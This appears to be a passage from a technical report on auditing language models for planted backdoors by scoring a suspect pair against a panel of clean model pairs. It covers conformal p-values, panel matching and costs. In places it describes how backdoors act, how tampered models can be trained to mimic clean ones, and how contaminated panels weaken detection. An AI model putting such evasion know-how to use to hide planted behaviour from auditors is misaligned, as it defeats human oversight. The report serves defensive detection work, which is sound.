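Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, score whole models rather than tokens. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer, asks a company to train an image classifier on given data by a given recipe, and then tests whether the company added a semantic backdoor. Such a backdoor makes the classifier put natural images of some unrelated kind into one of its classes, for example by labelling fruit as horses, and has no fixed trigger pattern.

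The authority trains its own pool of models by the same recipe, normally 14 clean and 14 with backdoors of its own choosing. The clean models differ only in their random seeds. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

s(suspect) = median of d(suspect, clean model i)

The researchers measure the distance d by running both models on a fixed set of images. For each image, they compute the cosine distance between the two models' raw class scores, and d is the standard deviation of these distances. The value of d is large when the models differ much more on some images than on others, as one would expect if a backdoor affects only some inputs.

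The median makes the score less dependent on any one clean model. It would also help with mismatched pairs, because an auditor who finds a difference between a suspect and a single reference model can't tell which of the two is unusual. If the suspect differs strongly from most of several reference models, it is more likely to be the unusual one.

The authority then picks the threshold that gives the highest value of Youden's J on its pool:

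J = share of backdoored models flagged + share of clean models passed − 1

J is 1 for a perfect threshold and 0 for guessing. It depends on the backdoored models as well as the clean ones. Suppose four clean models score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.22, and four backdoored models score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.175 flags every backdoored model and one clean one, and a threshold of 0.235 passes every clean model and misses one backdoored one. Both give a J of 0.75, and the researchers break ties by picking the higher threshold. If the authority adds a fifth backdoored model that scores 0.21, J is highest at 0.175, and the clean model at 0.22 becomes a false alarm even though the clean models haven't changed.

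A threshold set this way therefore tests whether the suspect looks more like the clean models or the particular backdoored models in the pool. It may be too high to catch a backdoor subtler than the ones in that pool.

### How well the pool worked

The researchers predicted each model in a pool from the others. They tried measuring distance on five sets of images: training images, test images, test images altered to fool the model, images generated from the model, and random noise. The table shows J for test images and for the best of the five sets, on models with ordinary training. The face task uses 100 people, and the other tasks have ten classes each.

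| Task | Architecture | J, test images | J, best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

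A J of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, improved the results. With test images, J then reached 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and on the milder of two Imagenette settings. Existing detectors that look for small trigger patterns did much worse. One, K-Arm, scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and zero on Imagenette.

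The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because Berta and colleagues used models from those tasks to choose their distance measure. The dog and face tasks are a harder test, and test images worked only moderately well on both. Picking the best image set afterwards raises the scores, but it requires models that the authority already knows to be clean or backdoored. The pools are also small, so the scores are uncertain. Even for a perfect J of 1.00 on 28 models, the researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 0.80, and for a J of 0.43 it extends down to 0.09.

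A more realistic test used 25 clean and 25 backdoored suspects, and some of the backdoored ones had been trained to give outputs close to a clean model's. With 180 models in the authority's pool, J was 0.48 for test images and 0.72 for images generated from the suspect. To generate these, the researchers search for images that the suspect confidently puts in a class even though its internal features for them differ from those of that class's training examples. For a suspect that labelled fruit as horses, the search produced fruit-like images. Instead of relying on a fixed list of prompts, an auditor of a language model could likewise search for prompts on which the suspect behaves oddly. The auditor would have to run the same search on clean models, because a search finds some odd behaviour in any model.

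Enlarging the pool of clean models beyond a small size barely improved the best results. That probably won't hold for mismatched pairs. Clean models that share an architecture, a dataset and a recipe differ only by chance, so a few of them show most of the variation. Clean language models from different developers also differ in those three choices.

### The cost of matching the recipe

Berta and colleagues' baseline requires the authority to know the training data and the recipe. They warn that a company could easily trigger a false alarm by training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) than agreed. They argue that this isn't necessarily a flaw, because the customer has been cheated either way. But it is a flaw for an auditor looking for planted behaviour, because a shorter training run is an ordinary difference, like Khilar's lower learning rate.

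The researchers estimate that the whole method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. That is feasible for small image classifiers, and the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the task stays secret. An auditor of a large language model can't train dozens of copies and rarely knows the developer's full training recipe. The clean pairs therefore have to come mostly from models that developers have already released, whose training histories the auditor only partly knows.

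## Choosing clean pairs that resemble the suspect pair

The suspect's rank among the panel's scores gives a valid p-value if the scores are exchangeable. The panel's scores S₁ to Sₙ and the suspect's score Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if, supposing the suspect is clean, reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Someone who saw the n + 1 scores without labels could then only guess which one was the suspect's.

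*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) considers two ways this can fail in prediction problems: the data points may come from different distributions, or the algorithm may not treat them alike. Both can happen in an audit, because the suspect may be much newer than the panel, or the auditor may spend longer tuning the suspect's map than the panel's.

No panel of released models will match a suspect exactly, but small mismatches have a limited effect on the false-alarm rate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this rate can exceed its nominal level by no more than a weighted sum of total variation distances, one for each panel member. Each distance is between the distribution of the data and the distribution after swapping that member with the suspect. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to 1.

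Suppose an auditor gives the suspect and each of 19 panel members a weight of 1/20. If 15 members have a distance of 0.02 and four poor matches have 0.30, the weighted sum of the distances is 0.075. A test designed for 5 per cent false alarms could produce up to 12.5 per cent, and the four poor matches account for four fifths of the possible excess. Nobody can measure these distances for language models, but the formula shows why an auditor should give poor matches less weight or leave them out. The auditor has to fix the weights before seeing any scores.

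### What to match

Berta and colleagues' clean classifiers differed only in their random seeds, but clean language models can differ in many more ways. For each property below, the auditor compares the gap between the suspect and the reference with the gap in each panel pair.

| Property | How to measure the gap |
|---|---|
| Parameter ratio | Logarithm of the ratio between the two parameter counts |
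| Width and depth | Ratios of vector lengths and of layer counts |
| Vocabulary | Size of each vocabulary, and the share of tokens in common |
| Dense or mixture-of-experts | Same or different; for mixtures, total and active parameters |
| Base or chat | Stages of training after the base model |
| Languages | Prediction error per byte on the same sentences in each language |
| Content policy | The developers' published rules, topic by topic |
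| Shared ancestry | Documentation, checked by tests on weights and outputs |

Width and depth belong on the list because they shift many similarity scores even between unrelated models. Design belongs there too, because it can make models differ even when their training data is the same. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model and found thousands of features that looked exclusive to one of them. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained on the same billion tokens of text, so neither their data nor a developer's policy can explain those features.

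Models of similar size can support very different sets of languages. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists 8 languages and 9 trillion training tokens for the small Llama 3.2 models, and more than 29 languages and 18 trillion tokens for Qwen 2.5. If the suspect supports 29 languages and the stand-ins support 8, that difference alone may make the suspect's residual on Korean prompts unusual.

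The auditor should match models on content policy using what developers publish, and avoid using the suspect's own refusals. A backdoor that weakens a model's safeguards may change how often it refuses. Matching the suspect with clean models that refuse as rarely as it does would then make part of the planted behaviour look normal.

Overall ability is another property worth matching. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard's data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often. These results are about answers, so they only suggest which properties might affect activations.

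### Token overlap between real tokenizers

Vocabulary is easy to measure exactly. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) counts 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.1, 151,646 for Qwen2 and 109,566 in both. The shared tokens make up 85 per cent of Llama's vocabulary and 72 per cent of Qwen's. To get one number that doesn't depend on which model comes first, the auditor can divide the shared tokens by all the distinct tokens in either vocabulary. This is the Jaccard overlap:

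109,566 / (128,256 + 151,646 − 109,566) = 109,566 / 170,336 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation for other pairs, using counts from that paper and from *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), gives some surprising results:

| Tokenizers | Vocabulary sizes | Shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 | 128,256 and 151,646 | 109,566 | 0.64 |
| GLM-Z1 and Qwen3.5 | 151,343 and 248,077 | 142,628 | 0.56 |
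| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 151,669 and 248,077 | 131,612 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 | 32,768 and 151,646 | 10,566 | 0.06 |

The vocabularies of two successive Qwen generations overlap less than those of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, so an auditor can't assume that models from one developer share a tokenizer. Models from different developers may also have related vocabularies. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 vocabularies are both built on the GPT-3.5/4 vocabulary.

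Counting conventions can distort these figures. The configuration file for Qwen2.5-3B gives a vocabulary size of 151,936, which includes padding, but the tokenizer has 151,665 entries. Tokenizers also use different symbols for a leading space, so a comparison of the raw files can count the same word as two different tokens. This may explain part of the very low overlap for Mixtral. The auditor should convert all tokens to plain text before comparing them.

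Rare tokens also count as much as common ones when two vocabularies are compared, although they hardly affect an audit. *XBridge* (2026) translated tokens from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5 on 100 samples from a question-answering dataset, and 97.1 per cent had a direct counterpart. Nearly all the mismatches were multi-digit numbers. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5, the figure was 87.8 per cent, and the mismatches included common English words. An auditor can calculate the same percentage for the audit's own prompts.

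### Tracing shared ancestry

A stand-in that shares a base model with the reference will probably score too low, because their activations started out the same. Documentation is the first place to look for such links, and the developer's name is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues sorted models from nine developer families into 11 lineage groups. They separated DeepSeek's R1 models built on Qwen and Llama from DeepSeek's own line, and also separated Qwen's mathematics models because their later training used a specialised corpus.

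Tests on weights can detect undocumented links between models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that shared ancestry. Weights reveal less about distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs without inheriting its weights. *Spanner* (2026), which measures lineage from weights alone, gives largely the same results as PhyloLM, which uses outputs, for fine-tunes and merged models. Their results differ for distilled models and for unrelated models from the same laboratory, so an auditor should use both kinds of test.

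Later training doesn't necessarily remove a teacher's influence. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found DeepSeek-R1's signature in the responses of all twelve models that other developers had made by further training two R1 distillations.

Shared teachers won't affect every score, however. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether a geometric pattern common to small models came from distillation. TinyLlama-1.1B, trained without a teacher, and Llama-3.2-1B, distilled from larger Llama models, scored the same to three decimal places. If an auditor has many candidates, it is safest to leave out any that share a teacher. With few candidates, it may be better to keep them and treat them as one lineage.

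### One reference or many

The auditor can pair the clean models in two ways. The fixed-reference design keeps the reference model from the suspect pair and compares it with a series of clean stand-ins for the suspect. The free-pair design uses any two clean models with gaps similar to those in the suspect pair. For an 8-billion-parameter suspect and a 4-billion-parameter reference, for example, the auditor could use any clean pair with a size ratio of about two and a similar token overlap. The smaller model must serve as the reference in every pair, because the direction of the map affects the residual.

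A simple formula shows the advantage of a fixed reference. Tabord-Meehan (2015), in *Inference with Dyadic Data*, studies statistics on pairs such as trading countries. In one of his examples, the error for each pair is the sum of an effect for each member and an effect for the pair. Adding an average μ and applying it to models g and h gives

score(g, h) = μ + a_g + a_h + e_gh

Here a_g is how much model g tends to differ from any partner, and e_gh is specific to the pair g and h. Suppose μ is 20 and the reference is a clean but odd model with an effect of 5. A clean, typical suspect will score about 25 against it. If most free pairs of ordinary models score between 16 and 24, the suspect will look tampered with. In the fixed-reference design, every stand-in's score includes the same 5, so the panel's scores also centre on 25.

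Fixing the reference model also narrows the null distribution. If model effects have variance σ_a² and pair effects have variance σ_e², the null distribution has variance 2σ_a² + σ_e² when both models vary and σ_a² + σ_e² when the reference is fixed. With σ_a = 3 and σ_e = 1, the standard deviation falls from 4.4 to 3.2, so the auditor can detect a smaller planted behaviour.

Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness*. In a table of scores with one row and one column per model, scores in the same row share a model and may resemble each other more than scores elsewhere. In their simulations, a method that compared scores within rows and columns often gave narrower prediction sets than one that pooled the whole table.

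The fixed-reference design needs stand-ins that resemble the suspect, and few may exist. With n stand-ins the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so six can't give a value below 0.14. An auditor can reuse the scores only in audits with the same reference, but could reuse a collection of free pairs with many suspects. If the reference has the same planted behaviour as the suspect, comparing them won't reveal it. Repeating the audit with a second reference from another lineage reduces this risk, but requires scoring every stand-in again.

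### Seven models, twenty-one pairs

The free-pair design provides far more pairs, but they are not independent. Seven models form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and each pair shares a model with ten of the other twenty. If one model is odd, all six of its pairs will have unusual scores.

Tabord-Meehan's formula can be used to work out how much the 21 scores are worth. The variance of a single score is 2σ_a² + σ_e². The variance of the average over all pairs of G models is

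4σ_a² / G + 2σ_e² / (G(G − 1))

Dividing the first variance by the second gives the number of independent pairs whose average would be equally precise. With seven models and no pair effects, this number is 3.5, half the number of models, because each independent pair requires two models of its own. If σ_a and σ_e are equal, it is about 4.8. It reaches 21 only if model effects are zero.

The usual rank test can give badly wrong results on such a panel. Suppose the suspect and the reference are both clean and neither appears in any of the panel's 21 pairs. If all 22 scores were independent, the suspect pair would have the highest score 1 time in 22, or 4.5 per cent. Suppose instead that each score is the sum of two model effects. If all nine models are ranked by their effects, the suspect and reference are equally likely to hold any of the 36 possible pairs of ranks.

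- With ranks 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, they always outscore the whole panel.
- With ranks 1 and 4, they do so if their sum exceeds that of the models ranked 2 and 3.
- With ranks 2 and 3, they do so if their sum exceeds that of the models ranked 1 and 4.

For any set of effects, exactly one of the last two conditions holds, so together they add one more chance. The suspect pair therefore ranks highest at least 3 times in 36 (8.3 per cent), nearly twice the nominal rate.

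Lunde and colleagues prove that a rank test on pairs can be valid under a weaker condition, joint exchangeability, which requires only that relabelling the models leaves the distribution of the whole table unchanged. Their test ranks the suspect pair among all the pairs in the table, including those that pair the suspect or the reference with a panel model, so the example has 36 pairs instead of 22. The false-alarm rate is then correct, but the test may lose power, because a planted behaviour would probably raise the scores of all eight pairs containing the suspect. If the suspect pair had the eighth-highest score, its p-value would be 8/36, or 0.22.

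Pairs can be dependent even when they have no model in common. Hounyo, Lin and Song (2026), in *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes*, report that income growth, after adjustment for national trends, had an average correlation of 0.32 between US counties less than 100 kilometres apart and 0.02 between counties at least 2,000 kilometres apart. Commuting flows in two pairs of counties may therefore be related if the counties in one pair are near those in the other. Similarly, two pairs of models may be dependent if a model in one pair was fine-tuned from the same base as a model in the other.

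When estimating the uncertainty of a panel's average, the auditor should therefore resample models or whole lineages, keeping all the pairs that involve each one together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) resamples models for this reason, and *Spanner* resamples lineages. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) provides a formula that groups all pairs containing the same unit.

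### A panel for an 8-billion-parameter suspect

Suppose the suspect is a dense chat model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, from a developer with no earlier models, and the reference is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table lists the chat or reasoning versions of eight open models as candidate stand-ins for the suspect.

| Candidate | Vocabulary | Relevant facts | Decision |
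|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 151,669 | Dense; same width as the reference | Include |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 151,343 | Vocabulary close in size to the suspect's | Include |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100,278 | Public training data; vocabulary related to the reference's | Include |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | Learned from a larger model's predictions; 42 layers | Include |
| Mistral 7B | 32,768 | Much smaller vocabulary | Include with low weight |
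| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 151,643 | Built on Qwen3-8B | Count as the same lineage as Qwen3-8B |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128,256 | Pruned and distilled from Llama 3.1 | Exclude |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 199,998 | Mixture-of-experts | Exclude |

These facts mainly cover vocabulary and ancestry. Before settling on the panel, the auditor would need to check each model's other properties in its configuration file and its developer's technical report. The final stages of training need particular attention, since some of these models learned to reason at length before answering and others did not.

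With five stand-ins, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. Using one stand-in from each of the ten other lineage groups in Wu and colleagues' pool would lower that minimum only to 0.09, and many of those models would match the suspect poorly. An auditor needs 19 stand-ins to reach 0.05. Adding several generations of models from each developer would increase the count, but it would also make the scores more dependent on each other.

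All eight candidates date from 2024 or 2025. A suspect released in late 2026 might stand out simply because it is newer and more capable, so the auditor should replace older stand-ins as documented models of the suspect's generation become available.

### What "clean" can mean

No one appears to have published a way to certify that a language model is clean. The evidence is strongest for a model that the auditor trained on inspected data. It is weaker for models such as OLMo 2, whose training data outsiders can search, although a search can miss poisoned documents. For most open models, the only evidence is that the developer has a reputation to lose and that nobody has reported a backdoor despite wide use.

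In practice, a "clean" panel consists of models that the auditor already accepts. A high score shows that the suspect is unusual compared with them, but a low score can't rule out a planted behaviour that the suspect shares with them, for example because every developer trained on the same poisoned web pages.

A panel with a few tampered models usually makes the test too cautious. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that with n₀ clean members, n₁ tampered ones and a nominal false-alarm rate of α, the true rate is at most

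α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of tampered members that score no higher than the panel's threshold. Take a panel of 19 with two tampered members that both score above every clean model. With α at 0.10, the threshold is the 18th lowest of the 19 scores, which belongs to the lower-scoring tampered member. One of the two tampered members therefore scores no higher than the threshold, so F is 0.5 and the limit is 0.10 − (2/18) × (0.90 − 0.50) ≈ 0.056. The true rate in this example is lower still. A clean suspect also scores below both tampered members, so its p-value is at least 3/20, or 0.15, and it never raises an alarm. But neither does a suspect whose planted behaviour produces a lower score than theirs.

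Tampered models can also score lower than clean ones, in which case they lower the threshold and cause false alarms. Bashari and colleagues consider this less common in practice, but an attacker could arrange it by releasing models trained to imitate a popular reference.

A tampered model affects a larger share of the scores in the free-pair design. If one of seven models is tampered with, it affects 6 of 21 scores (29 per cent) in free pairs, compared with one of seven (14 per cent) when the models are used as stand-ins.

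Bashari and colleagues found that removing the highest scores in case they come from tampered models can greatly increase false alarms, because it also removes clean models that happen to score high. They recommend using a limited budget to investigate the highest-scoring members and removing only those that prove to be outliers. This restored much of the lost power in their experiments, which used datasets where the right answer was known. An auditor who applies this advice to language models should remove a panel model only after finding a planted behaviour, and should expect some contamination to remain because investigators may miss a backdoor.

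### Which honest differences should count as normal

Even when every model in the panel is clean, the auditor has to decide how much the developers' policies may vary. For example, a panel of companies with similar content policies might have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while a more varied panel has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. If the auditor raises an alarm at two standard deviations above the mean, the threshold is 12 for the similar panel and 20 for the varied one. A clean model with unusually strict copyright rules scores 13, and a tampered model scores 14. Both scores are above the similar panel's threshold and below the varied panel's.

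For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken did not expect the copyright feature they found in GPT-OSS-20B, so they could not have chosen a panel to match it. The political features of the Qwen and DeepSeek models raise a harder question. Alignment with the Chinese government would stand out in a panel with no models from Chinese developers but look normal in a panel with many. Which panel is right depends on whether the auditor wants to detect that behaviour, and statistics can't settle that.

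Choosing a panel of intermediate variety only moves the threshold between these two errors. It may be better to divide the prompts by subject. On neutral subjects such as cooking or arithmetic, content policies should matter little, so the auditor can use a varied panel and still expect a fairly narrow null distribution. On sensitive subjects, the auditor can compare the suspect pair only with pairs from developers that publish similar rules. This approach is untested and would help most with triggers that appear in neutral text. If a backdoor acts only on dangerous requests, the auditor would still have to distinguish its effects from differences in refusal policy.

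The auditor could also report the suspect's rank in both panels. If the rank is high among similar developers but ordinary in the varied panel, an unusual policy is a plausible explanation, which the auditor can check against the developer's published rules. The auditor should choose both panels before scoring the suspect, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

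### What a panel costs

For each pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran three H100 processors for about 24 hours to collect activations (72 H100-hours), then trained a crosscoder on one H100 for another 24 hours. Each pair therefore took about 96 H100-hours, so 20 pairs would take about 1,920.

Reusing activations makes this cheaper. If the 72 hours divide equally between the two models in a pair, each model costs 36.

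| Panel | Activations | Training | Total H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs, nothing reused | 1,440 | 480 | 1,920 |
| One reference and 20 stand-ins | 756 | 480 | 1,236 |
| All 21 pairs of seven models | 252 | 504 | 756 |

The seven-model panel uses the least compute, but it may provide no more information than four or five independent pairs. With a fixed reference, adding the suspect to the panel takes another 60 H100-hours.

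To reuse activations, the auditor has to store them before matching tokens, because the matching depends on the pair of tokenizers. For a model of width 4,096, 100 million activations take up about 820 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Training each crosscoder with three seeds, which would help with unstable features, adds 960 H100-hours to a 20-pair panel.

At an assumed rental price of $3 per H100-hour, the 1,920 hours would cost about $5,800. For a well-funded auditor, finding 19 suitable clean models is probably harder than paying for the computation. Labelling features could cost much more. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 in each experiment, and at that rate 20 pairs would require 10 million. An auditor can avoid most of these queries by choosing a score that doesn't depend on feature descriptions and labelling features only if the suspect is flagged.

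## Turning clean-pair scores into a threshold

After scoring the panel, the auditor has to decide how high the suspect pair's score must be to raise an alarm. With only 10 or 20 clean pairs, there is very little data to base this decision on, and seemingly minor choices about the score and the statistics can change the verdict.

### Choosing the score

A planted behaviour that affects only a few prompts barely changes the mean residual. Suppose a typical residual has length 1, and the suspect's residual has length 10 on five prompts out of 1,000. The mean over all prompts rises only to 1.045, which is too small a change to detect if the means of clean pairs vary by 20 per cent. The mean of the ten largest residuals is far more sensitive. If it is about 2 in a clean pair, it will be about 6 in the suspect pair.

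An upper-tail score like this suits detecting a narrow trigger, if some of the prompts are close enough to it to produce a difference. It also picks up the prompts where the map is worst. The mean residual suits detecting tampering that changes how the model handles most text.

The third candidate, a count of flagged exclusive features, gives the auditor specific features to read after an alarm but requires more settings. In a dedicated crosscoder the auditor chooses how many features to reserve for each model, so a useful count includes only those that pass a further test. The auditor could take either of two tests from Jiralerspong and Bricken's work, Claude's judgement that a feature's description is concerning or an exclusivity score of 5. Both depend on a judge model and its instructions. A newer judge might flag twice as many features, so the auditor has to use the same version for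 every pair.

Before looking at the suspect, the auditor should write down the score, the layers, the prompts, the dictionary size, the share of reserved features, the training length and the false-alarm rate they will accept. If they try three unrelated scores and report the one with the lowest p-value, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent becomes about 14 per cent. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses the same kind of p-value to assess generated designs, requires the score function to be trained independently of both the calibration data and the new case.

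This rule is easy to break in part. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, detect backdoors in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They set their thresholds on clean data alone, but acknowledge that they chose the form of their score after seeing all five kinds of attack in their tests. That choice doesn't affect their false-alarm rate, but it may inflate their detection rates. An auditor can avoid this problem by developing the score on clean pairs from outside the panel and on behaviours they planted themselves.

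### The rank p-value

The simplest comparison uses only the suspect's rank. With n clean pairs,

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as large as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator of the p-value formula counts the suspect itself. If the scores are exchangeable, a clean suspect gets a p-value of 0.05 or lower at most 5 per cent of the time. With n clean pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 pairs and 0.01 for 99.

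Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. It comes from conformal prediction, which uses past experience to attach precise levels of confidence to new predictions (Shafer and Vovk, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, 2007). *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) shows that most of conformal prediction and the older rank tests follow from the same basic facts about exchangeability. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the method to decide whether a new case comes from the same distribution as a clean reference set, which is close to the auditor's problem.

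The formula requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, because it uses only their ranks. Taking logarithms of every score, for example, leaves the ranks and the p-value unchanged. The drawback is that a suspect scoring just above the highest clean score gets the same p-value as one scoring ten times higher.

Feature counts are whole numbers, so the suspect may tie with a clean pair. The formula counts ties in the suspect's favour, which is safe but slightly too cautious. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which documents a conformal prediction library, gives a smoothed version that multiplies the number of tied scores, including the new one, by a random number between 0 and 1. This makes the error rate exact. But a suspect with the highest of ten scores would then get a p-value below 0.05 half the time, depending only on the random number, so the smoothed version is a poor basis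 for an accusation.

### One panel can be unlucky

The 5 per cent guarantee holds on average over all the panels the auditor might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that p-values from an unlucky calibration set may be systematically too low.

Suppose the clean scores are independent and the auditor raises an alarm when the suspect outscores all 19 clean pairs. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent only if none of the 19 scores falls in the top tenth of the distribution of clean scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. By the same reasoning, about 38 per cent of panels of 19 clean pairs have a true rate above 5 per cent.

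*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) generalises this reasoning into a condition on the size of the calibration set. To be 90 per cent sure that the true false-positive rate is no higher than 5 per cent, an auditor who uses the highest clean score as the threshold needs 45 independent clean pairs, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that users with little data should ask for this kind of guarantee, because the average is a poor guide to the one predictor they will use. Pairs drawn from a panel of language models share models and lineages, so their scores are dependent and the true rate is even less certain.

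Stricter thresholds are even harder to estimate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) sets thresholds for a privacy attack by treating each reference model as the target in turn and taking the median. These thresholds became unstable at very low false-alarm rates, even though the paper used far more reference models than an auditor could collect as clean pairs.

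### A detector that works this way

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is the closest precedent for this step because its detector computes a conformal p-value for a whole model, in this case an image classifier. The defender trains up to 100 small clean classifiers, called shadow models, on a limited set of clean images. To score a classifier, the defender takes one image from each class, adds random noise to each image many times, and records how often the classifier picks each class. The score is the largest of these shares after averaging over the images. A backdoored classifier tends to score high because adding noise makes it assign many images to the attacker's chosen class.

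The shadow models learn from fewer images than real clean classifiers do, so they score higher. The researchers tested three datasets with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At first they had no false alarms, but the threshold was so high that they detected only 77 per cent of the backdoors on average. When they discarded the top fifth of the shadow models' scores as outliers, detection rose to 89 per cent, but false alarms on one dataset, CIFAR-10, rose to 25 per cent. Their theory predicts such a rise, because with many shadow models the upper limit on false alarms after this trimming is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24 per cent.

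Their p-value also leaves out the 1 in the numerator, which hardly matters with 100 shadow models. An auditor with a small panel should keep it, because with 19 clean pairs the rule without it would raise an alarm whenever the suspect ranked first or second, giving a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent instead of the intended 5. The researchers report similar results with only 10 shadow models, but with so few, the standard formula, which includes the 1, could never give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

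### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has nine clean pairs, which give 190, 230, 250, 270, 300, 320, 350, 380 and 410 flagged features. The suspect pair gives 480.

No clean pair scores as high as the suspect, so the rank p-value is (1 + 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.10, the lowest value possible with nine clean pairs.

The auditor can get a lower p-value by assuming that clean counts follow a normal distribution. The nine counts have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 72. The auditor computes

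t = (suspect − mean) / (standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n))

which is 180/(72.3 × 1.054), or 2.36. The factor √(1 + 1/n) allows for error in the estimated mean. The auditor then looks up 2.36 in a t-distribution with n − 1 = 8 degrees of freedom, whose heavy tails allow for error in the estimated standard deviation. The p-value is about 0.02. Shafer and Vovk trace this calculation to a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935 for predicting the next value in a series.

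Neuropsychologists use an equivalent test to compare one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case report on a person for whom words and sounds evoke tastes, explains that with fewer than about 50 controls, an ordinary z-score exaggerates how abnormal the patient is because it treats the estimated variance as if it were known. In the auditor's example, the z-score is 2.49, which would give a p-value of 0.006.

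| Method | p-value for 480 | Count needed for p ≤ 0.05 | What it assumes about clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.10 | None is high enough | Exchangeable with the suspect's |
| t on logarithms | 0.048 | 477 | Also that their logarithms are normal |
| t | 0.023 | 442 | Also that the counts are normal |
| z | 0.006 | 419 | Also that the mean and spread are known exactly |

The p-value drops from 0.10 to 0.02 only because of the assumption that clean-pair counts are normally distributed. The nine counts stop at 410, so they contain almost no information about how often a clean pair would reach 480. Counts can't be negative and often have a long upper tail, so it is just as reasonable to assume that their logarithms are normal. The p-value then doubles, as the second row of the table shows, and nine scores are too few to show which assumption is better.

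Assuming a shape for the score distribution can be worthwhile when there is enough data to check the assumption. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) presents an attack that tests whether an example was in a model's training data by comparing the model with shadow models. A purely rank-based version with N shadow models can't achieve a false-alarm rate below 1/N. To reach 0.1 per cent with 256 shadow models, the attack instead transforms the scores so that they look approximately normal, then fits normal distributions to them.

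An auditor with nine clean pairs can't do much to check the normal assumption. They should report the rank p-value as the main result and put the t-based one beside it, with its assumption stated. If they need a threshold at 0.05 and can't find ten more clean pairs, they have to assume normality, and they should choose between counts and logarithms before scoring the suspect.

### Adjusting for size and vocabulary

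The panel's pairs rarely have exactly the same gaps as the suspect pair. If scores rise with the size ratio, a suspect with a large ratio may score high for that reason alone. The auditor can estimate the effect by regression:

expected score = b₀ + b₁ × log₂(size ratio) + b₂ × (1 − token overlap)

The auditor fits the coefficients to the clean pairs by least squares, then compares the suspect's score with the score expected for its own gaps.

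Suppose the nine invented pairs have the size ratios below. The example leaves out token overlap to keep the arithmetic short.

| Size ratio | Flagged features | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190, 250, 270 | 237 |
| 2 | 230, 320, 350 | 300 |
| 4 | 300, 380, 410 | 363 |

The count rises by about 63 with each doubling of the size ratio. The standard deviation around the fitted line is 50, compared with 72 around the overall mean. The verdict on 480 flagged features now depends on the suspect pair's size ratio:

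| Suspect pair's size ratio | Expected count | p-value for 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.006 |
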